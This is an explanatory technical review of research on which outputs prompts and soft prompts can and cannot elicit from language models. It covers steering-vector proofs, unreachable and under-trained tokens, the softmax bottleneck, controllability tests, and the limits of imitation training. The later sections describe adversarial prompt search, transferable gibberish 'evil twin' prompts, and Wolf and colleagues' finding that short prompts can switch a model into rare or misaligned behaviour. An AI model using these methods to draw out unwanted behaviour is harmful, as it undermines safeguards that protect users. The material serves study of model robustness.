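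The proof treats the squared distance between the activations of a steered prompt and an ordinary one as a function of the model's weights. If the model uses smooth functions such as GELU, this distance is real-analytic, meaning that a power series describes it around every point. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of probability zero, just as x² − 2 is zero at only two points on the number line. So the proof only needs to find one setting of the weights where the distance isn't zero to show that the two activations coincide with probability zero when the weights are drawn at random. Summed over all pairs of prompts, this probability is still zero. The result also holds for trained weights, by an earlier theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues.

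Mishra and colleagues prove this for randomly drawn steering vectors and for vectors computed the usual way, as the difference between average activations on two sets of prompts. They also consider a vector chosen to make a steered activation equal to that of another prompt. The two activations then match at one position but almost surely differ at the next.

The result is about exact equality, which is a strict requirement. A random number between 0 and 1 is almost surely not a fraction of two whole numbers, but there are fractions as close to it as you like. A model accepts prompts of limited length, so the number of prompts is finite and there must be gaps between their activations, but nobody has measured how large the gaps are. Mishra and colleagues leave the question of closeness to future work.

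The theorem also assumes exact real numbers, while computers round. An activation of Llama-3.2-1B holds 32,768 bits, slightly fewer than a prompt of 2,000 tokens, so some prompts of that length must give identical activations at the last position. The theory for exact numbers rules this out. The "probability zero" result therefore doesn't carry over to a real computer, but that doesn't show that any prompt matches a steered activation. Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem doesn't cover rounding to fewer bits, though a 4-bit version of Llama-3.2-1B behaved similarly in their experiments.

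### How far the experiments support the theorem

The experiments used small versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma, with half a billion to a billion weights, two steering vectors per model and ten prompts per vector. SipIt, a program from Nikolaou and colleagues, reconstructs a prompt from its activations. It tries every token at the first position, keeps the one whose activation matches, and moves on to the next position. It recovered the original prompts from ordinary activations, but with steered activations it failed at the first token every time, and even the closest token's activation was far from the steered one.

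That is a complete search for prompts of the same length, because the activation at the first position depends only on the first token. But it is an easy test of the theorem, because Llama has only 128,256 possible activations at that position. At the hundredth position there are vastly more, and one of them might come much closer to a given steered activation. The experiment doesn't measure how close.

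A prompt can also reproduce steered text without reproducing the steered activations. Mishra and colleagues asked Llama-3.2-1B to copy a text that it had written while steered. It copied the text word for word, although its activations at those positions still differed from the steered ones. As with soft prompts, many different activations lead to the same text. The paper's summary that no real prompt exhibits the steered behaviour is therefore correct for internal states but too strong for text.

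Soft prompts can also match the steered activations. By Jiang and Haghtalab's theorem, the layers below the point of steering are surjective, so some sequence of input vectors produces exactly the steered activations for a prompt without steering. These vectors are not token embeddings. The match covers only the prompt, because steering continues to add λv at every position the model generates, which a soft prompt can't do.

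### Can one prompt make a model compute any function?

The results so far concern prompts that produce one particular output. Universal approximation requires a single prompt that makes the model compute a chosen function on every input that follows. Theorems of this kind differ mainly in which model weights they allow.

Wang, Chauhan and colleagues (2023) proved in *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* that, for any required accuracy, there is a transformer that can approximate every function in a certain class when given the right soft prompt. The transformer's weights and the prompt length are the same for all these functions, and only the soft prompt has to change. The inputs and outputs of each function are sequences of m vectors, each with d components between 0 and 1. The functions must also be Lipschitz, meaning that the output changes at most L times as much as the input,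 for some fixed L.

Their transformer is essentially a huge lookup table. It rounds every component to a multiple of some step δ, which leaves a finite number of possible functions. The weights store the outputs of every function, and the prompt gives the number of the function to use. If the sequences consist of two single-component vectors and δ is 0.1, there are 100 rounded inputs and 100 rounded outputs, which makes 100^100 = 10^200 functions. Each prompt vector holds one digit, so the prompt needs 200 vectors. The number of layers grows with the number of different inputs the transformer must tell apart, counting the prompt as part of the input, so this example needs more than 10^200 layers.

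The theorem therefore shows that prompting has no limit that applies to every transformer, but it shows very little about trained models. Wang and colleagues also give a version for generation, in which every output vector becomes an input. This version doesn't conflict with the two-step theorem of Jiang and Haghtalab, because vectors with components between 0 and 1 are never far apart, so a large enough C allows all of them.

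### Two examples that no prompt can fit

Wang and colleagues prove that for a single-layer transformer whose weights meet fairly mild conditions, one can construct two examples that no soft prompt of any length can make the model fit.

At the last position, attention returns a weighted average of a vector computed from the example alone and a vector p computed from the prompt. Both examples end with the same vector, so p is the same for both, and only its weight in the average can differ. Suppose the example parts are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and both averages have to equal (0, 0, 1). For the first example, p must have a negative first component and a second component of zero. For the second, it must have a first component of zero and a negative second component. No p can meet both conditions, however many vectors the prompt has.

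An experiment on a layer with ten-component vectors confirmed this. Once the prompt reached a certain length, adding more vectors no longer reduced the error, while a small change to the weights brought it almost to zero. The proof doesn't extend to deeper models, which could process the prompt and the example together before the last layer.

Wang and colleagues have one result that holds for models of any depth. If the output of every attention and network block changes by less than its input does, the model never maps two different inputs to the same output. A soft prompt with vectors of limited size then can't teach the model examples that share an output. They did not show that trained language models meet this condition.

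### A prompt for a random, untrained model

Earlier universality theorems relied on specially constructed weights, which training might never find. *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (Hsu and Lai, 2026) avoids this problem by using random weights with no training. Its network has a single attention layer and outputs one number.

Their prompt makes attention imitate a standard method of estimating a function from samples, the Nadaraya–Watson estimator. The estimate at a point x is an average of the sampled values, in which nearby samples count more:

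estimate(x) = [sum of w_i·y_i] / [sum of w_i], with w_i = exp(−(distance from x to x_i)² / 2h²)

Suppose a function equals 2 at 0.4 and 6 at 0.9, and h is 0.2. At x = 0.5, these two samples get weights of 0.88 and 0.14, and their weighted average gives an estimate of about 2.5. Softmax attention also averages with exponential weights, so its formula is nearly the same. Each prompt vector stores one sample. To produce the correct attention weight and value, the vector must satisfy two more linear equations than x has components. The vector has many more components than that, so a solution exists with probability 1 when the model's weights are random.

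The average also includes the vector for x itself, which the estimator doesn't account for. Hsu and Lai add a constant to the scores of all the prompt vectors, which makes x's own share negligible.

For functions that are at least Lipschitz, on a domain with D dimensions, the average squared error falls roughly as n^(−2/(2 + D)), where n is the number of prompt vectors. Halving the error takes four times as many vectors in two dimensions and 64 times as many in ten. In tests on a sphere, the prompted network was almost indistinguishable from the estimator it imitates. A network with trained weights and no prompt barely learned the function, because a single attention layer with only one input vector can't do much.

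The prompt contains all the information about the function, and the random weights only read it out. So the existence of a soft prompt for a task doesn't show that the model learned anything about it. But the theorem doesn't cover deep networks, or the residual connections, layer normalization and causal masking that language models use. Extending it to outputs that are whole sequences is also left for future work.

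### Memory limits for any transformer

These theorems establish that suitable prompts exist, though some of the theorems need very long ones. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers*, by Meyer and colleagues, proves limits on what prompts can do, and these hold for arbitrary weights. The information in a soft prompt can grow at most in proportion to the prompt's length, which fits the capacity measurements, and a given transformer can retain only a limited amount of information however long the prompt is.

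Wang and colleagues' lookup table respects the proportional limit, because its prompt is just long enough to number all the functions. Hsu and Lai's error keeps falling as the prompt grows, but this is consistent with the fixed ceiling because their prompt vectors also have to get larger as n increases. If the vectors have a limited size, adding more of them eventually makes little difference, because attention averages over the prompt and many points in a limited region have about the same average effect as a smaller, well-chosen set.

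The table lists the inputs and outputs each theorem allows, and what the theorem implies for a model that people can only use by typing.

| Theorem | Allowed input | What counts as output | What follows for a deployed text model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and Haghtalab, one run | A free vector at every position | The final activation at every position | No guarantee for any text, because typed prompts can't supply arbitrary vectors |
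| Jiang and Haghtalab, two steps | A soft prompt of any length | Two output vectors, with the first fed back as input | No text is ruled out, because the model feeds back tokens |
| Mishra and colleagues | Any text prompt | An exact match with a steered activation | Typing almost surely can't recreate the internal state, but may produce the same text |
| Wang and colleagues, universality | A soft prompt, with specially built weights | An approximation of any Lipschitz function | Nothing direct, because no trained model has such weights |
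| Wang and colleagues, two examples | A soft prompt of any length, for a single layer | An exact fit to both examples | Nothing direct for models with many layers |
| Hsu and Lai | A soft prompt, with random weights in one attention layer | An approximation of a function with one number as its value | Nothing direct, though a prompt that works need not reflect anything learned |
| Meyer and colleagues | A soft prompt, with any weights | The information the model takes from the prompt | Longer prompts add control at most in proportion to their length, up to a ceiling |

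## Which outputs can no prompt produce?

Proving that an output is unreachable requires showing that every allowed input fails to produce it. The counting limit only bounds how many texts short prompts can reach, so it doesn't prove that any particular text is unreachable.

Evidence that no prompt can produce a particular output comes in three strengths. The strongest is a proof from the model's weights, which can cover every possible input, but so far researchers have such proofs only for single parts of a model. A statistical guarantee is weaker. It comes from drawing many inputs at random and covers only the kind of input drawn. The weakest is a search that finds no such prompt, as in the experiments on single words.

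### Tokens that can never be the most likely

Proofs are easiest for the model's last step, where the score of each token v is the dot product of its fixed output vector w(v) and the final activation h:

s(v) = w(v)·h

A prompt can influence the next token only by changing h. If no h gives a token the highest score, no prompt of any kind or length can make that token the most likely one.

Suppose h is a single number and the vocabulary has three tokens, a, b and c, with output vectors −1, 0.2 and 1. Their probabilities at T = 1 depend on h as follows:

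| h | a (−1) | b (0.2) | c (1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.696 | 0.210 | 0.094 |
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 0.2 | 0.266 | 0.338 | 0.396 |
| 1 | 0.085 | 0.284 | 0.631 |

Token a has the highest score whenever h is negative, and c has the highest score whenever h is positive. Token b never scores higher than both, because its output vector is a weighted average of theirs (0.2 = 0.4 × (−1) + 0.6 × 1). Its score is therefore the same weighted average of their scores, which can't exceed the larger of the two. Greedy decoding never produces b, except possibly at the exact tie at h = 0. Sampling can produce it, with a probability of up to about 0.34.

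The same argument works for longer vectors. A token can never be the single most likely next token if its output vector is a weighted average of other tokens' output vectors, meaning it lies in their convex hull. With two-dimensional vectors, for example, this rules out any token whose vector lies inside the triangle formed by three others.

Some models also add a fixed number, called a bias, to each token's score. If b has a bias of 0.5 and the others have none, b scores highest when h is between about −0.42 and 0.63. But if the earlier layers always gave h an absolute value above 1, b would still never score highest. For models with a bias, a proof that no prompt can produce a token therefore needs an assumption about the size of h.

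Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022), in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, tested seven language models and 143 translation models for such tokens. For each token, their program starts with an h equal to the token's own output vector. If another token scores higher, the program reflects h across the boundary where the two tokens tie, and it repeats this up to 2,500 times or until the token ranks first. For the few remaining tokens, a slower exact method either finds an h that ranks the token first or proves that there is none with components between −100 and 100.

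Every token in the seven language models, which included GPT-2 and BERT, could rank first. Thirteen of the translation models, all from one family of 32, had tokens that couldn't. Most of these tokens were single characters or fragments of garbled text, and only two were word stems. A model can usually still produce words with those stems by spelling them with other tokens.

Such tokens are rare because output vectors have many dimensions. If 10,000 output vectors are random, Grivas and colleagues expect none of them to lie inside the convex hull of the others once the vectors have more than about 30 dimensions. Real models use hundreds or thousands.

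With well-chosen weights, h needs only two numbers for every token to be reachable as the most likely one. If the output vectors are evenly spaced around a circle, each token is the most likely when h points towards its vector. Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Lost in Backpropagation*, prove a stronger result for vectors of two or more numbers. For a vocabulary of any size, some choice of weights gives the most likely token its correct probability as accurately as desired. The circle would be impractical, though, because with 50,000 tokens and a radius of 1, h would need a length of about 127 million to make a token just 2.7 times as likely as its neighbours.

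If the test by Grivas and colleagues finds no h that makes a token rank first, no prompt can make it rank first, given the limit on the size of h. If the test does find such an h, the earlier layers may still never compute anything close to it from a prompt, so the test can't prove that a token is reachable.

*Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024) describes how to find such tokens from a model's outputs alone, without access to its weights. Every list of token scores the model produces is a combination of the same few thousand lists, so enough outputs reveal the whole range of possible scores. No one seems to have published such a test for the leading models of 2026.

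### Tokens that barely appeared in training

The output layer allows some tokens to get the highest score, but the model almost never produces them. Developers usually build the tokenizer separately from the model, often from different text, so the vocabulary can contain tokens that hardly occur in the model's training data. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) credits Rumbelow and Watkins with first documenting the problem in 2023, when they found tokens that GPT-2 and GPT-3 could not repeat correctly.

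Land and Bartolo (2024) searched for these tokens systematically in *Fishing for Magikarp*. Each training step slightly lowers the scores of tokens that are not the correct next one. Tokens that are never correct are pushed in a similar direction, so their output vectors end up alike. This similarity is one sign of such tokens, but for most models Land and Bartolo used a simpler one, an unusually short input vector. They tested the most suspicious 2% of each vocabulary with repetitive prompts that give normal tokens a high probability, and counted a token as under-trained if its probability stayed below 1% on every prompt.

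| Model | Vocabulary | Tokens tested | Under-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 50,257 | 999 | 67 |
| Pythia 6.7B | 50,277 | 993 | 14 |
| Llama 2 7B | 32,000 | 639 | 20 |
| Llama 3 8B | 128,256 | 2,540 | 556 |
| Gemma 7B | 256,000 | 5,117 | 800 |
| Gemma 2B | 256,000 | 5,117 | 3,161 |
| Qwen1.5 32B | 151,646 | 2,966 | 2,450 |

Under-trained tokens typically make up 0.1% to 1% of the vocabulary. Land and Bartolo tested all 49,575 tokens of OLMo 7B, an open model, and found 191 under-trained ones. Of these, 175 were in the 2% of tokens flagged as most suspicious, so checking only that 2% would have missed 16.

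A model's failure to repeat a token does not prove that no prompt can produce it. Grivas and colleagues found that every GPT-2 token can rank first, yet in the largest version 67 tokens stayed below 1% probability even with prompts meant to make the model repeat them. To repeat a token, the model must also recognize it in the input, and the input vector of a token it has hardly seen carries little information. A different prompt might therefore produce a token that the model fails to repeat. Land and Bartolo used a few fixed prompts and did not optimize any.

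On Falcon-7b, the search by Bhargava and colleagues missed 330 of 616 random targets. Under-trained tokens can explain only a few of these failures. If 1% of Falcon's vocabulary were under-trained, the 616 targets would include about six such tokens.

Godey and Artzi's experiment with an artificial language is a cleaner case of a model failing to learn an output it could in principle produce. Each sequence repeats one randomly chosen token, and suitable weights could reproduce the language almost perfectly. Godey and Artzi trained models with activations of 576 numbers on vocabularies of 1,024 to 131,072 tokens. In their samples, the model with a 16,384-token vocabulary repeated its starting token correctly, but the one with 131,072 tokens mostly wrote other tokens, although each token should have occurred about 300 times in training. They attribute this to the output layer, which has to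 compress the feedback on every token's score into 576 numbers. GPT-2, Pythia, Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen3 lose between 95% and 99% of this feedback.

### A limit for one attention layer

A prompt can affect the text after it only through attention, so a limit on attention could in principle rule out some outputs. Bhargava and colleagues prove such a limit for a single layer in their self-attention control theorem.

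Take one position in the fixed starting text. The layer computes a value vector from each input vector, gives it a positive weight, and returns the weighted average. Let g be the total weight of the starting text and y0 the layer's output when there is no prompt. Let w be the total weight of the prompt and p the weighted average of its value vectors. With the prompt, the output is

(g·y0 + w·p) / (g + w)

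Suppose someone wants the output y\*. Let m be the length of the misaligned part of y0, which is the component perpendicular to y\*. The output can equal y\* only if the prompt cancels this part, so w times the length of p must be at least g·m.

The prompt can do only so much. The weight of each prompt vector is the exponential of an attention score, and that score is at most some number α. The total weight of k prompt vectors is therefore at most k·e^α. If no value vector of the prompt is longer than C, then y\* is unreachable whenever

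m > k·γ, with γ = e^α·C / g

Both limits come from the weights and the inputs:

C = σ_v·M_u and α = σ_q·σ_key·M_u·M_x / √d

M_u and M_x are the lengths of the longest vectors in the prompt and the starting text. Each σ is the largest factor by which one of the layer's three weight matrices can stretch a vector, and d is the number of components in the vectors the layer compares. If the condition holds at even one position of the starting text, the target is unreachable.

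For example, let g = 30, C = 2, m = 1.5 and α = 1. Then γ is 0.18, and k·γ is 1.45 for eight prompt vectors and 1.63 for nine. The theorem rules out producing the target with eight vectors, but not with nine.

If α is 10 instead, e^α is 22,026 and γ is 1,468, so the theorem excludes a single prompt vector only if m, the length of the misaligned part, is greater than 1,468. But y0 is an average of value vectors, so if the starting text's vectors are no longer than the prompt's, m can't exceed 2 and the theorem excludes nothing.

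Under the same condition on lengths, the theorem can exclude a target only if k·e^α is smaller than g. When the attention scores within the starting text are near zero, each of its tokens adds about 1 to g. With a starting text of 32 tokens and a prompt of ten, α would have to be below 1.16. With the same prompt and α = 10, the starting text would need more than 220,000 tokens. The bound is loose because α is calculated for the worst case throughout, with the longest vectors pointing where the matrices stretch them most. The theorem also gives no limit for soft prompts whose vectors can be arbitrarily long, since both C and α grow with M_u.

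Even a tight bound for one layer wouldn't carry over to a whole model. The theorem treats the vectors of the starting text as fixed, which is true only in the first layer. By the second layer, the prompt has changed these vectors, which also changes g and y0. Residual connections and the networks between attention layers change the vectors further. The theorem also concerns an exact output vector, while a whole region of final activations can make the same token most likely. Bhargava and colleagues leave the extension to complete transformer blocks as an open problem.

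Meyer and colleagues describe how these regions shrink as the output gets longer. The final activations that lead to a given next token form one region, those that lead to a given pair of tokens starting with it form a smaller region inside the first, and so on. Suppose one vector of 2,048 numbers determined the whole output, and all regions for outputs of the same length were equally large. With Llama 3's vocabulary, the width of the regions would halve about every 121 tokens. After 1,931 tokens it would have halved 16 times, which is as fine as 16-bit numbers can distinguish. Counting bits gives the same limit. There is no simple test for whether a particular long text has such a region, because the tokens after the first depend on the activations of the whole prompt.

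### Which next-token distributions are out of reach?

The output layer limits whole distributions far more strictly than single tokens. In the three-token example, a and c have equal probabilities only at h = 0, where all three tokens have a probability of one third. No prompt can therefore make a and c each 45% likely and b 10% likely. Llama-3.1-8B computes 128,256 scores from an activation of 4,096 numbers, so it can't match most distributions exactly either.

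This mismatch is called the softmax bottleneck, and *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (2017) states it as a theorem. The true log-probabilities of text form a table with a row for each context and a column for each token. The table's rank is the size of the largest set of rows in which no row is a linear combination of the others. If the rank is more than one above the number of dimensions in the activation, the model gives the wrong distribution in at least one context, whatever its weights.

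Some restrictions remain even if activations are large. If the output vectors satisfied king + woman = queen + man exactly, the scores would satisfy the same equation for every h, so "king" and "woman" could never both outrank "queen" and "man". Chang and McCallum reported in 2022 that analogies of this kind limit the distributions language models can express.

However, an exact match is rarely necessary. *The Softmax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities of the Most Likely Tokens* (Basri and Jacobs, 2026) proves that even a random output layer can accurately set the probabilities of a fairly large number of top tokens, and derives an upper limit on how many probabilities any output layer can specify. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) describes the bottleneck as a partial limit in practice.

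In *Distribution Prompting*, Wang, Zhu and Shi (2025) chose target distributions and searched for prompts that would reproduce them as closely as possible. They sorted the targets by entropy, the average surprisal of a token drawn from the distribution. Entropy is zero if one token is certain, 2 bits if four tokens are equally likely, and about 17 bits if all the tokens in Llama 3's vocabulary are equally likely. They made each target by adjusting random scores until the distribution had the required entropy. They then optimized prompts of five tokens or five vectors to minimize the KL divergence between the target and the model's output, and kept the best result from several random starts.

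In GPT-2, Llama-3.2-1B, Falcon-7B and Llama-3-8B, output distributions with very low or very high entropy were easy to approximate with prompts, and those with moderate entropy were hard. Soft prompts came closer than text prompts but still failed on many moderate-entropy targets, and longer prompts didn't change the pattern. Models with random weights showed the same pattern, so training isn't the cause. Wang, Zhu and Shi suspect the transformer architecture or the softmax function, but leave the cause open.

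The softmax bottleneck probably explains much of why random target distributions of moderate entropy are hard to reach. When entropy is low, a few tokens hold nearly all the probability, and a model can set the probabilities of a few tokens accurately. When entropy is high, a model can do well by making all tokens about equally likely. If it makes them exactly equal, the KL divergence is the maximum entropy minus the target's entropy, or about 1 bit for a 16-bit target on Llama. A random target of moderate entropy is harder because its probability is spread over many tokens in a pattern that the model would have to reproduce token by token. Llama-3.2-1B would have to fit 128,256 random scores with a hidden state of 2,048 numbers.

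Their other results are consistent with this account. At the same moderate entropy, targets were easier to reach if one token had a much higher probability than the rest. Distributions taken from other language models were also easier to reach than random ones, and so were distributions from the same model after the researchers shuffled which token got which probability. Language models usually concentrate probability on a few tokens, and shuffling doesn't change that.

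Wang, Zhu and Shi also generated 100 targets by giving Llama-3.2-1B random tokens as a prompt and recording its output distribution. Text prompts came closer to these than to random targets of equal entropy. A prompt produced each of the model-generated targets, so if that prompt was within the search's five-token limit, any remaining gap comes from the search. The theorem implies that almost none of the random targets can be matched exactly, but no one knows how much of their gap is due to the search.

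### A guarantee from random inputs

Cheng and colleagues get their guarantee by drawing inputs at random instead of searching. If a random input produces some value with probability p, then m independent draws all miss it with probability (1 − p)^m. With N possible values, the chance of missing at least one with probability p or more is at most N·(1 − p)^m. Setting this bound equal to δ gives the sample size stated earlier, m = log(δ/N) / log(1 − p).

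For N = 10, δ = 0.05 and p = 0.01, m is 527.2, so 528 samples are enough. If a value never appears among them, the experimenter can conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of such inputs produce it. Lower values of p require many more samples. Detecting a value that one input in a billion produces would take about 5.3 billion.

One of the main experiments measures whether people can control how formal a model's writing is. The user asks for a story with a given formality between 0 and 1, and a separate neural network scores the result. With a tolerance of 0.1, the range divides into ten intervals, so N is 10. If the score misses the request, the program replies that the story was too formal or too informal and gives the requested and measured scores. This continues for up to five turns.

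A model counts as controllable for an interval if the user can reach it from at least 90% of starting texts. Cheng and colleagues estimate this by drawing many starting texts and keeping only the intervals reached from all of them. If the reachable set for each of 57 starting texts had a 5% chance of being wrong, all 57 sets would be right only about 5% of the time. The method therefore uses a stricter δ for each starting text, which takes more samples.

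Without examples in the request, none of the three models covered the full range within five turns, and all three tended to write too formally. With five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B covered it by the fifth turn, but SmolLM3-3B did not. The feedback often made the models overshoot the requested value instead of settling on it.

Among Qwen models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, larger ones covered more of the range of formality after one request without examples. But a model that can write at every level of formality may still not produce the level the user asks for. The 14B model missed the requested level by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for random guessing.

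The results also depend on the task. Gemma3-4B was almost perfectly controllable when asked for an even or odd number or for a string of one to ten characters, but its formality was much harder to control. Greedy decoding and sampling gave similar overall results.

The missing outputs may still be reachable despite these failures. Cheng and colleagues checked by hand that some inputs do produce the extreme values of formality. The random inputs in the experiment all come from one template and mostly differ only in the number requested. If a model answers "formality 0.1" with a formal story, drawing more numbers between 0 and 1 may never produce an informal one. A request for a text message between teenagers might produce one immediately, but the template never generates that request.

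Optimized prompts are even further from such a sample, so the guarantee doesn't apply to them. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't transfer to another distribution of inputs, to other starting texts or to another way of scoring.

They mention estimating reachable sets under adversarial inputs as a future use. This would require an experimenter to draw the inputs from a search, for instance by running GCG towards each target from many random starting points. A failed search takes 11 to 20 minutes on Falcon-7b, so 528 such runs would take four to seven days on one processor. The guarantee would cover only the prompts that this search tends to find.

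## Does training on human text limit what an optimized prompt can bring out?

The limits discussed so far come from the number of prompts and from how models are built. Training on human text may add another, if the model learns to write only what people would write, whatever prompt a search chooses. An optimized prompt could then make the model write rare text, but only text that some person would have written in the same context.

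### What a human limit would have to guarantee

Let p(y|x) be the probability that people continue a text x with y, and let q(y|x) be the model's probability for the same continuation. A real human limit would be a bound of the form

q(y|x) ≤ C·p(y|x) for every prompt x and every continuation y

where C is a fixed number that isn't too large. Suppose C is 10 and one person in a million would continue x with y. The model then produces y after x at most about once in 100,000 tries. Because the bound covers every x, a search gains nothing by trying prompts that no person would type.

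A perfect imitator meets the bound with C = 1, but it would still write some very strange text, because people do so when asked. Someone who reads "Please copy this string exactly", followed by random letters, will usually copy the letters, so the bound allows a model to do the same. The bound rules out a random string after a prompt that gives a reader no clue to it.

The constant also has to hold for whole texts. If the model gives each token at most 1.1 times its human probability, a 100-token text can be up to 1.1^100, or about 14,000, times as likely from the model as from people. The bound has no meaning for soft prompts, because people don't read or write freely chosen vectors, so there is no human p(y|x) to compare with.

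### Why low average loss doesn't guarantee it

Let ε be the KL divergence between human text and the model that remains after training. It splits into one part for predicting the prompts themselves and one part for the continuations:

ε = [divergence on prompts] + [sum over all x of p(x)·D(x)]

Here D(x) is the KL divergence between the human and the model continuations after x, and p(x) is how often people write x. No term can be negative, so each p(x)·D(x) is at most ε, and therefore

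D(x) ≤ ε / p(x)

Suppose ε is 50 bits for a whole text. A gibberish prompt of 20 tokens from Llama's vocabulary, at about 15 bits per token, has a probability of around 2^−300 in human text. The divergence after that prompt is then at most 50 × 2^300, or about 10^92 bits. Even a model that assigned every token the same probability would have a divergence of at most 1,500 bits on a 100-token continuation, so the bound doesn't rule anything out.

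An ordinary passage of 100 tokens also has a probability of about 2^−300, so the bound is just as weak for any single passage. But ordinary passages are common as a group, so a model that did badly on many of them would have a high average loss. If ε is 50 bits, at most half of the prompts people write can have a divergence above 100 bits. Gibberish is too rare to affect the average much. If it makes up one millionth of human text, a model could have a divergence of 1,500 bits after every gibberish prompt and add only 0.0015 bits to its average.

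The average is also weak for a second reason, which applies even without a prompt. KL divergence in this direction heavily penalizes a model for giving too little probability to human text, but barely penalizes it for giving some probability to text no person writes. Suppose a model imitates human text perfectly 99% of the time and otherwise samples from a distribution r, which contains only inhuman text. Every human text is then 1% less likely than it should be, so the KL divergence is log2(1/0.99), or about 0.0145 bits, for a whole text rather than for each token. Yet this model breaks the bound for every C.

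*A note on the evaluation of generative models* (2015) gives an extreme example of this, a model that produces noise 99% of the time and samples from a good model the other 1%. Its log-likelihood is at most log2(100), or about 6.6 bits, lower than the good model's. For images of just 32 by 32 pixels, competing models' log-likelihoods can differ by thousands of bits, so the noise would hardly affect the ranking.

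Sampling from real language models shows that they do not write noise 99% of the time, but it is much less useful for finding rare faults. If r had a weight of one in a million, only about one in a thousand sets of a thousand samples would include it, and it would add about 0.0000014 bits to the loss. A search could still find r if some prompt makes it much more likely than the rest of the model.

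### Prompts as evidence about the writer

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, work out how a prompt does this. They treat the model as a mixture of distributions, for example one for each source of its training text. For one behaviour of interest, they group the sources that show it into a component A and all the others into a component B:

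P(text) = α·A(text) + (1 − α)·B(text)

The number α is the weight of A before any prompt. By Bayes' rule, a prompt x changes the odds in favour of A to

[α / (1 − α)] × [A(x) / B(x)]

Suppose A consists of the logs of whaling ships and has a weight of one in a million. If someone prompts the model with sentences from such a log, each sentence is likelier under A than under B. Say the average difference is 0.5 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), so that each sentence multiplies the odds by e^0.5, or 1.65. For a weight of 99% the odds must reach 99, which takes n sentences, where

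n = [ln(1/α) + ln(99)] / 0.5 = (13.8 + 4.6) / 0.5 ≈ 37

| Sentences in the prompt | Weight of the ship's logs |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% |
| 10 | 0.015% |
| 20 | 2.2% |
| 28 | 55% |
| 37 | 99.1% |

As the prompt grows, the model barely changes for a long time and then switches within about 15 sentences. The prompt length needed grows only with the logarithm of the rarity, so if whaling logs were a thousand times rarer, the prompt would need just 14 more sentences. Wolf and colleagues prove a theorem of the same form with slightly larger constants. With each sentence's behaviour scored from −1 to 1, the theorem guarantees in this example that 40 sentences bring the model's expected score within 0.01 of the component's own.

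Any distribution can be split into two parts like this, so the mixture is a weak assumption. The theorem also requires each further sentence to add at least a fixed amount of evidence for component A, however long the prompt already is, and this may not hold. After 20 sentences of a ship's log, for example, component B would also assign high probability to more of the log, because some of its writers quote old documents, so the next sentence would add little evidence for A. In an appendix, Wolf and colleagues cover the case where the evidence per sentence declines slowly, which requires longer prompts.

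They also tested the idea on Llama 2 13B chat. Nobody can extract a model's real components, so they used a copy of the model fine-tuned to lack the original's agreeableness. The two models differed by about 20 nats per sentence on text the copy wrote, and about three such sentences were enough to make the original answer in the copy's manner. For the version without assistant training, which is closer to an imitator, the evidence per sentence was about a fifth as large.

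### Does the mixture stay human?

After any prompt, the mixture's output probabilities are a weighted average of those of its components. So the model can never be more likely to write y after x than its most willing component is:

q(y|x) ≤ max[A(y|x), B(y|x)]

If every component is a group of human writers, no prompt takes the model beyond what one of these groups would write. This is the best theoretical support for the claim that models trained to imitate people stay in the human range. Prompts can still reach a very wide range of text, because a few dozen sentences can single out a group that wrote only one text in a million.

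The support depends on every component being human, which training doesn't ensure. If the inhuman distribution r has a weight of 1% and each sentence in its style also adds 0.5 nats of evidence for it, 19 such sentences raise its weight to 99%. r is therefore easy to reach for the same reason that rare human writers are.

It also has little bearing on gibberish prompts, because Wolf and colleagues build their prompts by sampling from the component they want, so the prompts read like its normal text. A gibberish prompt is very unlikely under every component, but only the ratio of those probabilities matters. If a 20-token string has a probability of 2^−280 under component A and 2^−300 under component B, it multiplies the odds of A over B by 2^20, about a million, which is enough to bring a one-in-a-million component to even odds. The difference is only one bit per token, and it could easily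 be an accident of training, since no component learned much from such strings. A search that tries thousands of strings is looking for these accidents.

### Keeping to meaningful sentences

Soatto and colleagues avoid the problem of gibberish by considering only meaningful inputs. They call a sentence meaningful if someone could build it by cutting, joining and completing pieces of text found on the internet. Such a sentence can be false or senseless, as long as a person might have posted it. They then assume that a well-trained model turns meaningful inputs into meaningful outputs with high probability, and that every meaningful sentence has some meaningful input that leads to it.

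Within this space the model is controllable and stays human-like, but they assume both properties rather than derive them from training. They also concede that gibberish takes a model outside its training distribution, where nobody can predict what it can reach. The restriction therefore excludes the gibberish prompts that most searches find.

Their definitions are too loose to measure anything. A model counts as well-trained if, for some threshold θ, every sentence it produces with a probability of at least θ is meaningful. A model that gives all tokens equal probability passes at θ = 0.01, because none of its sentences has a probability that high. The set of meaningful sentences also depends on how short the pieces may be. Soatto and colleagues exclude single tokens but set no minimum length, and with pieces of two or three words, nearly any string of common words would qualify.

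### Gibberish that acts like an ordinary prompt

Perhaps gibberish prompts are less foreign to the model than they look. *Prompts have evil twins* takes an ordinary prompt, has a model write replies to it, and searches for another prompt that makes those replies as likely as possible. For "Describe the star formation process.", using 100 replies from Vicuna-7B, the search found a garbled string that included the words "of stars efect". Its KL divergence from the original prompt was 4.4, compared with 16.3 for "What leads to the creation of new stars?", which was GPT-4's guess at the prompt after reading the same replies. The garbled string therefore imitated the original better than the fluent paraphrase did.

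The researchers then ran 100 of these garbled twins on other models and had GPT-4 judge whether the replies answered the original prompt. Seventy-five got the top mark on Gemini Pro, 62 on GPT-4 and 36 on Claude 3 Haiku, compared with 71 on Vicuna-7B. Twins that relied on quirks of Vicuna's weights would probably not work on models from other companies.

The transfer is less surprising given that the best results came from searches that started with GPT-4's guess, and many of the twins still contain the important words. For example, the twin for a question on how to aerate soil includes "aerate soil". Searches that started from arbitrary tokens did only about as well as GPT-4 itself.

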